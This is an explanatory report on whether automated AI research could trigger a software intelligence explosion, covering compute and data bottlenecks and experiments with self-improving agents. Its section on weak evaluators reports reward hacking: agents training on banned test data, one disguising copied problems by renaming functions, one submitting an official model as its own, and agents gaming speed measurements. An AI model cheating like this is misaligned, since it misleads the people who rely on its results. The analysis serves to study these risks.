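The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years that no single project is likely to get far ahead of the others. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he said that most innovation consists of many small improvements made in different places, which people copy and trade, so a team that tried to improve its AI alone would give up nearly all of them. Hanson thinks growth could speed up enormously, but he expects the acceleration to be spread across the economy.

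Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, and Matthew Barnett reach a similar view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They calculate that research and development produced only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. About half came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. So they would expect most of the value of an AI that could do any job to come from ordinary work.

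They also expect AI to take over most ordinary jobs before it can do everything a researcher does. To show why, they reviewed 14 tasks that an occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that only six could be done by abstract reasoning alone. The others included preparing tissue samples and directing studies. Erdil didn't expect AI to take over even the ordinary jobs quickly. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about two years after ChatGPT came out, he defended a forecast of roughly 30 years until AI could do everything people do remotely.

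Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, however, because AI researchers don't do laboratory work with physical samples. Ball argues that much of their work is software engineering, where automation has advanced fastest. Erdil and Barnett would answer that research also requires long-term planning and coordination with other people. It does, but AI systems could learn those skills without learning to do laboratory work.

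The figures on economic growth don't settle the matter either, because research can be a small part of the economy and still speed up dramatically inside one company. Erdil and Barnett seem to recognise this, since they treat the software loop as a separate question. They say an explosion through software alone would be "about as likely as not" if research effort were the only input. But they consider it unlikely because they think research also needs data from experiments, so a lab would soon have to wait for more chips. Their case therefore depends far more on the supply of compute than on the 20% figure.

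Erdil and Barnett also cited as evidence that programmers have been automating parts of research for decades, first with software libraries and then with AI coding tools, without a dramatic acceleration. That evidence has since weakened, because the speed-up METR found at Anthropic, though still a long way from an explosion, is more than the marginal benefit they described.

Hanson would have to reconsider if one lab pulled steadily away from its rivals using ideas that its own AI systems had produced. Erdil and Barnett's view would be harder to defend if a lab had automated nearly all of its research while most office work elsewhere still needed people.

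### Whether today's methods are enough

Some sceptics think the loop would stall because the labs are improving the wrong kind of system. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that a model trained mainly to predict text doesn't learn how the physical world works and so can't plan well in it. Chollet's related worry, in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, is that the focus on ever-larger models has blurred the difference between memorised skills and general intelligence. He expects the field to move to systems that can adapt to new problems and develop their own solutions.

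If they are right, automated researchers that only refined language models would reach a plateau. But those researchers could also look for a different design. LeCun's argument rules out an intelligence explosion only if language models can't find a design to replace them, which is a much stronger claim than saying they can't become superintelligent themselves. His point about the physical world also matters less for AI research, most of which happens on computers.

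Still, inventing a new kind of system may be the hardest part of research to automate, and the models' poor record at judging research proposals is a reason to doubt they can do it. LeCun's position would be much weaker if an AI built on a language model came up with a fundamentally different design, without people pointing it in that direction, and the design outperformed existing models at full scale.

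Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object more broadly to the idea of sudden change. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades. They argue that after a method is invented, people still have to build useful products and reorganise their work around them. They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous.

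This argument is strong for hospitals and banks but weaker for an AI lab, which can start using its own model as soon as it is trained. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy even if progress inside the labs became extremely fast. Their view matters more for the loop if AI systems need long use outside the lab to become good at real work. An AI that went from a lab's own tests to reliable work in unfamiliar organisations, with little feedback from outside users, would be evidence against that need.

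Ball describes an outcome between their view and Good's, which he calls the *bearish* scenario. In it, automated research makes AI progress much faster, but the technology stays recognisably the same, and most people don't notice the difference because AI was already improving faster than they could follow.

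## Whether computing power and data would hold progress back

Erdil and Barnett doubt that software alone could set off an explosion, mainly because they expect automated researchers to run short of chips. Suppose a lab's AI workforce grew a hundredfold overnight while its supply of chips for experiments stayed the same. The new researchers could read papers, argue and write code, but each would have, on average, a hundredth of the chips for experiments that a researcher has today. Their progress would depend on how well extra thought can replace experiments.

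Every leading lab can add to its stock of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. But automated labour could grow much faster than that.

### What a hundred times the labour would buy

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and a lab responds by using 2% more compute per worker, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output.

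Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add this idea to the growth model. Their version replaces research labour with research effort, which combines experimental compute K and labour L:

effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute counts relative to labour. If the weights are equal and σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L). If K and L are both 1 today, 100 times the labour raises effort to 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98, and even infinitely many researchers would raise it only to 2. If σ is 1, effort is the square root of K × L, so 100 times the labour gives 10 times the effort.

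The table shows more cases, all with equal weights and fixed compute.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | no limit |

Using the 0.83 case, Davidson finds in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. A year's progress would then take 12 days, but the speed-up wouldn't last if ideas kept getting harder to find. If λ and β are both 1, each doubling of software quality would take a lab working at that limit twice as long as the one before. Starting from Chan and colleagues' 4.5 months per doubling, the lab would get six doublings in the first year, compared with fewer than three at today's pace, and only about one more in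 the second.

Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause explosive growth without AI. When σ is above 1, the long-run condition for explosive growth no longer depends on compute, and an r above 1 is enough.

If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight on labour has to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two-thirds in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which leaves one-third for labour, so r would have to exceed 3. That is close to the top of even their interval for language models.

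### What the labs' choices suggest about σ

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, so they looked at how much the labs increased their compute per employee in response.

Measured this way, σ was 2.58, which would make researchers and chips easy to substitute for each other. But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the lab's largest models, and those models kept growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that counts how many near-frontier experiments a lab can run, calculated by dividing its research compute by its training compute. This version gave a σ of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add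 nothing without extra experiments.

The results differ because each calculation cost less every year, but a near-frontier experiment needed so many more calculations that its price rose faster than wages. The same purchases therefore look like labs switching to a cheap input when the input is measured as compute, and like labs paying ever more for something they couldn't do without when it is measured as near-frontier experiments.

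Neither result is very solid. Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of their equation, so the second version's nearly perfect fit does little to support it.

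The estimate of 2.58 is shaky too. It dropped to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but the new estimate is below the threshold of 1, although its margin of error includes 1.

Both of them later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive because the data are poor and because it is unclear whether labs need more experimental compute as their training runs grow. Chan and colleagues note the same uncertainty. They say that if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is not possible.

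A newer theoretical paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models when AI labour can replace human labour. It explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it may not help show whether compute would hold progress back.

### How labs divide their research compute

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that about 10% of this went to the final training runs of released models, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training data that models generate), and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took about 23% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies.

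The OpenAI figures are approximate. Epoch AI pieced them together from press reports about investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. It also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over.

Still, OpenAI probably wouldn't spend billions on exploration if a few more researchers could replace it, which supports Erdil and Barnett. But such a large budget also leaves room for savings. Denain and Wu say that chips tend to do less useful work during experiments than in final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. Agents that work through the night could recover some of this lost time, but only until the chips are fully busy.

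AI researchers also need chips to run, so a lab with a fixed stock of chips has less compute left for experiments when it runs more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Algorithms that need scale

Even if a lab could find better algorithms with few experiments, it might lack the training compute to benefit from them. Hans Gundlach and colleagues studied this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Anson Ho discusses in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. They compared modern transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of language model, at different amounts of training compute. At 10^15 arithmetic operations, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. With 30 times as much compute, it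 was 26 times as efficient. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

Most of that gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other innovations tested added very little. So some of the apparent progress may come from labs scaling up a couple of old discoveries rather than making new ones. A closed loop with a fixed supply of chips would lose that source of progress.

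Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme model:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Suppose T is 10. If A rises from 5 to 10, capability doubles from 50 to 100. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 100 because compute is now the limit. In the usual model, where C = A × T, capability would reach 10,000.

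If the lab later doubled its training compute to 20, capability would rise to 400. The discoveries would still be valuable, but the lab could benefit from them only as fast as new chips arrived.

Cunningham and colleagues say Gundlach's team showed "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. Ho finds the evidence less decisive because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure requires extending the trend across another five powers of ten. He also points out that capabilities had improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute. The small experiments are good evidence that some gains depend on scale, but nobody outside the labs seems to have measured how large the effect is in frontier models.

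Ho also makes a correction in the other direction. He thinks software now improves about tenfold a year, rather than the threefold that earlier estimates of r assumed, though his 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold. With research effort unchanged, that would roughly double r. Overall, he now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before studying the question, because he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck. He still gives roughly a 15% chance that software would improve 100,000-fold in a year once AI has automated the research.

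### Whether the data would run out

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software had become ten times more efficient each year, the total gain would have been about a millionfold, and Ho doubts that the differences between the two designs can explain a gain that large. One explanation is that the gains depend on scale. The researcher Beren Millidge offered another in 2025, arguing that "most algorithmic progress is data progress".

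According to Ho, Millidge argues that developers used to train on messy web pages and now use heavily processed text, much of it synthetic, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also pay a lot for it. Surge AI, a data supplier, had over $1 billion in revenue.

Ho thinks the strongest part of the argument is about synthetic data and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But distillation requires a better model to learn from, so while it can help a lab catch up or cut its costs, a lab already at the frontier would need something else to get further ahead.

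Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. If progress mostly comes from data that people produce, the supply of human writing, rather than chips, could limit how much a million automated researchers achieve.

People who doubt that a shortage of data would hold progress back argue that models can already learn from their own attempts in mathematics and programming. A model tries a problem many times, an automatic check shows which attempts succeeded, and the model learns from the results. Chan and colleagues think this could work well for AI research, because agents can quickly test a change and see whether it speeds up their own progress. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI systems could help design the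 practice tasks, but they expect filtering web text to give only a one-time boost.

This addresses the shortage of text well but worsens the shortage of chips, because every attempt uses compute. For many ideas about training large models, the only reliable check is to train one.

Automatic checks are also rarer outside mathematics and computing. In biology, for example, progress may depend on slow and expensive laboratory results. The forum post *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that an isolated AI improving itself against benchmarks would only appear to approach superintelligence, because its gains would not carry over to the outside world.

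Cunningham and colleagues allow for something similar by separating the narrow capabilities that speed up AI research from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into the loop. The loop might therefore keep running despite a shortage of real-world data, and produce a system that is superb at AI research but mediocre at medicine. AI research would then accelerate without producing superintelligence.

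It's unclear whether Millidge's claim makes an explosion less likely. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill wrote that evidence for the claim could lower their estimate of the chance of an explosion. But in February 2026, Ho wondered whether automated researchers could cause one just by building better practice tasks.

### Doing more with the same chips

Eth and Davidson respond to the compute problem in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by arguing that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need. If a lab's training methods become ten times as efficient, it can repeat last year's experiments with a tenth of the compute.

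Chan and colleagues point out that this may not be enough, because the same gains also make the final training run more efficient. A lab that keeps using all its training chips gets a much better model for the same compute. If its researchers need to test ideas at that model's scale, each test takes as many chips as before. More efficient experiments therefore help only if researchers can learn what they need from runs well below the frontier.

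Small experiments can to some extent substitute for large ones. Researchers already use scaling laws, which predict a large model's performance from much smaller training runs. If a lab could rely on experiments a thousandth of the frontier size, it could run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model, but show that a fixed advantage, however large, doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To change them, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments.

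They may not be able to do so indefinitely. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas look bad at small scale but work at large scale. Training models to reason step by step would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, so a lab that only ran small tests might have dropped the idea.

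A larger research workforce could also choose and design its experiments more carefully. This would save the most compute if AI systems became good at predicting which ideas will fail. So far, they can do this only in some situations.

Some historical evidence supports the optimists. A commenter on Davidson's post argued that the ratio of researchers to compute has varied by orders of magnitude without either one becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this persuasive and concluded that σ should be above 0.83 if the relevant input is raw compute. He thought the argument was weaker if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments, and Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle which of the two is relevant.

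### The experiment that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues propose that a lab randomise how much research labour and experimental compute each team receives, then compare the teams' progress. This would avoid the main weakness of the historical data, in which staff, chips and models all grew together. Because the experiment would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour to reduce the cost. They also suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

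AI labour would also make experiments more informative. If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling the researchers at fixed compute raises research effort by a factor of 1.33 if σ is 0.5, 1.41 if σ is 1, and 1.47 if σ is 2.58. Research is too noisy for a lab to tell these apart reliably. With a hundred times the labour, the factors are 1.98, 10 and 35. Few labs could hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but labs could run a hundred times as many agents on one team's project.

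The lab would need to repeat the trial with larger models to find out whether the need for experiments grows as frontier models advance. It would also have to test the best ideas in a full-sized training run, which only a handful of companies could afford.

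## Whether AI agents can do the whole of AI research

A software intelligence explosion would need AI systems that can do a researcher's whole job, no matter how many chips the lab has. In published experiments, agents have improved programs, their own tools and even their own weights, but they nearly always had an automatic score that showed whether a change had helped. They have done much worse on open questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents could do all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions.

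### Loops that rewrite code

Google's AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary coding loop that found faster code for matrix multiplication. A language model writes variants of the best programs so far, and a script discards any that give wrong answers and ranks the rest. The loop can succeed even if most variants are bad, because a bad variant wastes only the time it takes to test. But people choose the problem and write the scoring script, and the loop doesn't change the language model.

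The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same method to the agent itself. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built it in 2025 with researchers at the University of British Columbia. An agent edits its own code, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks and stores the good ones in a branching archive. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine would have had to prove that a change was beneficial, while this system requires only a good test score. Sakana AI reports that the system raised its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by 30 percentage points, more than doubling it.

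The loop improved the code around a language model but did not change the model itself. Kirgis and colleagues note that parts of the search process also stayed fixed. An agent that programs better should be better at editing its own code, but SWE-bench measures only programming. The gain is therefore indirect evidence that later versions were better at making improvements.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this with AIDE², a system built by the company Weco AI. AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a fixed budget in dollars and a task with a numerical score, such as training a model to make better predictions. It tries changes until the money runs out, then submits one solution. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code, runs the new version on the whole set of tasks,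 and keeps the rewrite only if the average grade goes up. The grades come from data that the inner agent never sees, so it can't do well just by fitting the scores it is shown.

The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites in eight days, and seven of them raised the best grade, from 0.703 to 0.778 overall. A research agent that Weco's engineers had spent two years developing scored 0.749. The final AIDE² agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, which the original tasks didn't cover.

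The changes were practical. The first agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put its full history into every prompt. The final agent switches between five strategies and reads short summaries instead. The summaries made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks, which leaves more of a fixed budget for trying solutions.

The outer agent never changed during the run, so this result doesn't show an agent getting better at improving itself. The outer agent was Weco's human-engineered agent, running on a stronger model than the agents it was rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate "ignition test". They put the best agent from the first 50 rounds in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-engineered agent, giving each three runs of 50 rounds from the same starting code. The average final grades were 0.780 for the AI-improved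 agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one.

The AI-improved agent reached that level after about 20 rounds, compared with about 40 for the other. That could be a real advantage, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because three runs are too few to tell. Both averages also ended very close to the main run's 0.778. The tasks may have had little room left for improvement, which would have hidden a difference between the two agents.

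### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a 27-billion-parameter model change its own weights, the numbers set by training. The model had access to its graded answers to mathematics problems and a limited number of test runs. The researchers blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out what was going wrong and write the new values itself.

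The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. At least part of the gain came from fixing a simple fault. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached its length limit, and after the edit fewer answers reached that limit. The edit may have reduced such failures more than it improved the model's mathematical ability.

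Fan and colleagues report that accuracy only went up over eight sessions, but the model withdrew its edit in five of them, and every session started from the original weights. The improved model never did any editing, so the experiment can't show whether it would have edited better.

Smaller models from the same family did badly. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 4-billion and 9-billion models broke themselves with their edits. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. This kind of loop seems to need a fairly capable model to start, though four models from one family are not much evidence.

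### Training small models

Some experiments are closer to the daily work of an AI lab. Post-training turns a base model, which can only continue a text, into one that follows instructions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on a single high-end chip to do this on their own. Each run paired one of four small base models with one of seven benchmarks, and the agents had to find their own data and choose their own methods.

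The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The companies that made the models had reached 51.1% with their own post-training. The base models scored 18.1% without any further training when the prompt included a few worked examples, so 23.2% is a smaller achievement than the rise from 7.5% suggests. Rank and colleagues say that an agent can raise scores a lot just by teaching a model to put its answers in the right format.

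Agents did beat the companies on a few narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma 3 to score 89% on function calling (writing correct commands for other software), compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google was building a general assistant, while the agent only had to do well on one test.

Newer agents have narrowed the gap. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) gives results for three of the four base models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol brought one of them, Qwen3-4B, to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. The agent's version scored higher on function calling (93.5% to 84%) but much lower on creative writing (13.6% to 49.2%). Unlike a story, a function call has a right answer that an agent can check against.

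Progress can come from how the agents' work is organized as well as from their own ability. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised PostTrainBench scores by giving the agent a more structured workflow, such as separate steps for planning, preparing data and evaluating results.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, tests a different part of the job. Since May 2024, people have cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) used the contest to try out a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers would make equal progress. A lab gets more from the agent than from people if its budget is below the horizon, and less if it is above.

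METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that each 1% gain in speed costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. It then ran six models on the problem, spending up to $10,000 on a run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were zero. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300. Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster and had a horizon of $3,300. Each of these two gains was about as large as that from one or two typical human contributions.

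The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people could get a 1% gain for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if the same gain cost them $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. METR thinks its agents wasted money on experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but it doubts that a cheaper setup would have led to larger speed-ups.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' work and judged about 70% of their ideas good enough to include, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". One he liked was a faster way to load data, which GPT-5.5 found by measuring where the program lost time. People have contributed some much deeper ideas. One contributor invented Muon, a training method that the makers of much larger models have since adopted.

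In an earlier review of the contest's history, METR found that four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person, and rated none of the four deep. Most of the recent human records weren't deep either, so this doesn't show that agents have shallower ideas. One agent also noticed that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug people had missed for months.

One contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That is unsurprising when a training run takes two minutes. At a frontier lab, where a test can take weeks, an agent that needs hundreds of attempts to find a good idea would cost far more to run.

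### Writing a whole paper

In all of these experiments, people had already chosen the problem and the measure of success. Sakana AI's AI Scientist comes up with ideas itself, then runs the experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. In 2025, its makers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a large AI conference, where the reviewers didn't know who had written them. One paper scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the makers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. *Nature* published an article on the system on 26 March 2026.

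One success in three at a workshop is a modest result, and peer review is a noisy test. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS, another large AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A company can also generate many papers cheaply and mention only those that are accepted, although the number of submissions is public in this case. Another system, Zochi, got a paper into the main proceedings of a conference, but people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

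Kirgis and colleagues tried a different approach, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question from a good paper that was not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. They then asked the researchers who wrote the paper, and who had spent months on the same problem, to grade the result.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The first, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas language models take on and how well people can control them. The second, from the University of Toronto, was about detecting when the tabular data given to a model has changed in character.

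Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for chips, full internet access and five days, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended to six. It could also ask AI reviewers to criticise its drafts. People also stepped in to fix a bug in the agent software and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

The authors gave the first paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the second 1 out of 6 ("strong reject"). They complained of badly chosen data and experiments, unsupported conclusions and unclear writing.

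The engineering went much better. The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

Both agents responded poorly when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The agent studying personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it settled on one after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, although it had more than 100 hours left. It had tested the approaches only on small or artificial datasets, yet its paper concluded that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this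 "a huge leap".

The agents' own AI reviewer kept rejecting the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents added caveats, narrowed their claims and carried on, where a good researcher might have started again. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent and broke the conference's page limit despite explicit instructions.

Kirgis and colleagues sort these problems into five kinds: poor judgment of what counts as publishable research, lack of creativity when a plan fails, failure to backtrack, poor awareness of time and money, and losing track of instructions. They disagree about whether "creativity" is the right word for the second, which some see as faulty reasoning or as getting locked into an early belief.

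### How much two rejected papers show

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders weren't neutral. They knew an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, were on the core team, and the evaluation paper discloses that some of the team doubt an imminent runaway to superintelligence. But it's hard to attribute the result to bias alone, since the agents' own AI reviewer had also rejected the drafts.

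The comparison with people is also incomplete, because the original authors had months and nobody gave a human team the same question and six days to answer it. The agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. More time probably wouldn't have helped them much, though, because they didn't use all the time they had.

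A more capable model might do better. Kirgis and colleagues first tried Opus 4.8 with its extended reasoning switched off, and the papers were clearly worse than with it on. They also repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent did better at finding a real dataset that suited the question, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

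OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test newer models on more papers, but they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Their results describe the agents of mid-2026 and may already be out of date.

It is also unclear how much of a frontier lab's work resembles these two questions. If most progress comes from raising well-defined scores, agents could take over much of the work while remaining poor at open-ended research. But the open-ended research would then become the kind of bottleneck Thorstad expects.

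### When the evaluator is weak

Agents have done best where a program can check each attempt quickly and reliably. The agent then doesn't need good judgment, because it can try a hundred bad ideas to find one good one. When no such check exists, the agent has to judge its own work, and the two rejected papers show that it can do this badly.

If the check has a flaw, a loop that searches hard enough is likely to find it and raise the score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat, because a loop that keeps whatever scores highest will keep a successful cheat, and the next round will build on it.

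PostTrainBench produced many examples of cheating. Its rules banned training on the test questions, but some agents did so anyway. In one case, Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. An agent running on Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train its model, so it handed in the model's official version.

An AI judge flagged Opus 4.6, the top scorer, for using test data in 12 of its 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suspect that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But the judge flagged none of the runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second with 21.6%, so more capable agents don't necessarily cheat more.

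Chance can also make a loop record false progress. If 100 equally good agents took a noisy test, the best score would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above their true level, and a loop that simply kept the winner would record that gap as an improvement. Something similar happened to GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 in the speedrun, and METR noticed only because it measured the results again.

AIDE² suggests that a well-designed loop can limit the problem. Srikanth and colleagues had agents write faster code for single steps of a model's computation, then checked whether the code was still faster inside a real training program. The first agent had gamed the isolated measurement in 55% of cases, the final agent in 32%, and Weco's human-engineered agent in 39%. Nobody had selected the agents for gaming it less. Hidden grades may have helped, because they favour changes that still work on new data,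 but Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites made the difference. Even a rate of 32% would be far too high for a loop that no person checks.

Good checks take a lot of resources. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) found that testing changes accounted for 75–94% of what three self-improvement methods spent on improving their agents. They also tried a much simpler method, in which the agent keeps a short note of lessons from the tasks it has failed. This method was at least as accurate in every setting, though some of the differences amounted to a single task, and it used about 66–71% fewer tokens. It still depended on a reliable check, since the agent had to know which tasks it had failed.

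*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) goes further and runs no test tasks during the loop. The agent writes several modified versions of itself, compares their code and merges the parts that fit together, with only basic checks on the result. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, this method raised the agent's score on a harder version of SWE-bench from 60% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% in the same comparison but took almost nine times as long. In programming, then, a loop may work without much of the testing, perhaps because a model can often assess a change from the code alone.

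Work on an open research question is harder to judge by reading, and the closest thing to an automatic check is an AI reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues think that if AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, labs could use them to train agents and might make quick progress. The agents' own reviewer correctly rejected their papers, but this doesn't show that it can recognize good research, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendation too much weight. The twelve models tested on SoundnessBench were also too optimistic about research proposals. To test AI reviewers further, someone could give them the original authors' papers and the agents' papers without saying which are which.

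## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI agents can speed up research without doing a researcher's whole job. It is hard to say by how much, because people often confuse four numbers that measure different things.

A lab could give several accurate answers to whether AI is speeding up its research, depending on what it measures. Suppose AI writes 90% of the code at a lab where researchers used to spend half their time programming, and this makes the programming ten times faster. Each researcher then works about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half of the job takes as long as before. If chips count for two-thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, and the lab gets no new ones, its research as a whole speeds up by a factor of only about 1.2. Even then, its models might improve no faster than they did last year if good ideas have become harder to find.

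### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that over 80% of the lines added to the company's production code are attributed to Claude in the company's records. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code.

The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were presumably useful, but they didn't take four years off the development of the lab's next model.

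OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is about 25 hours of agent time per human workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. But running time doesn't show whether an agent achieved anything.

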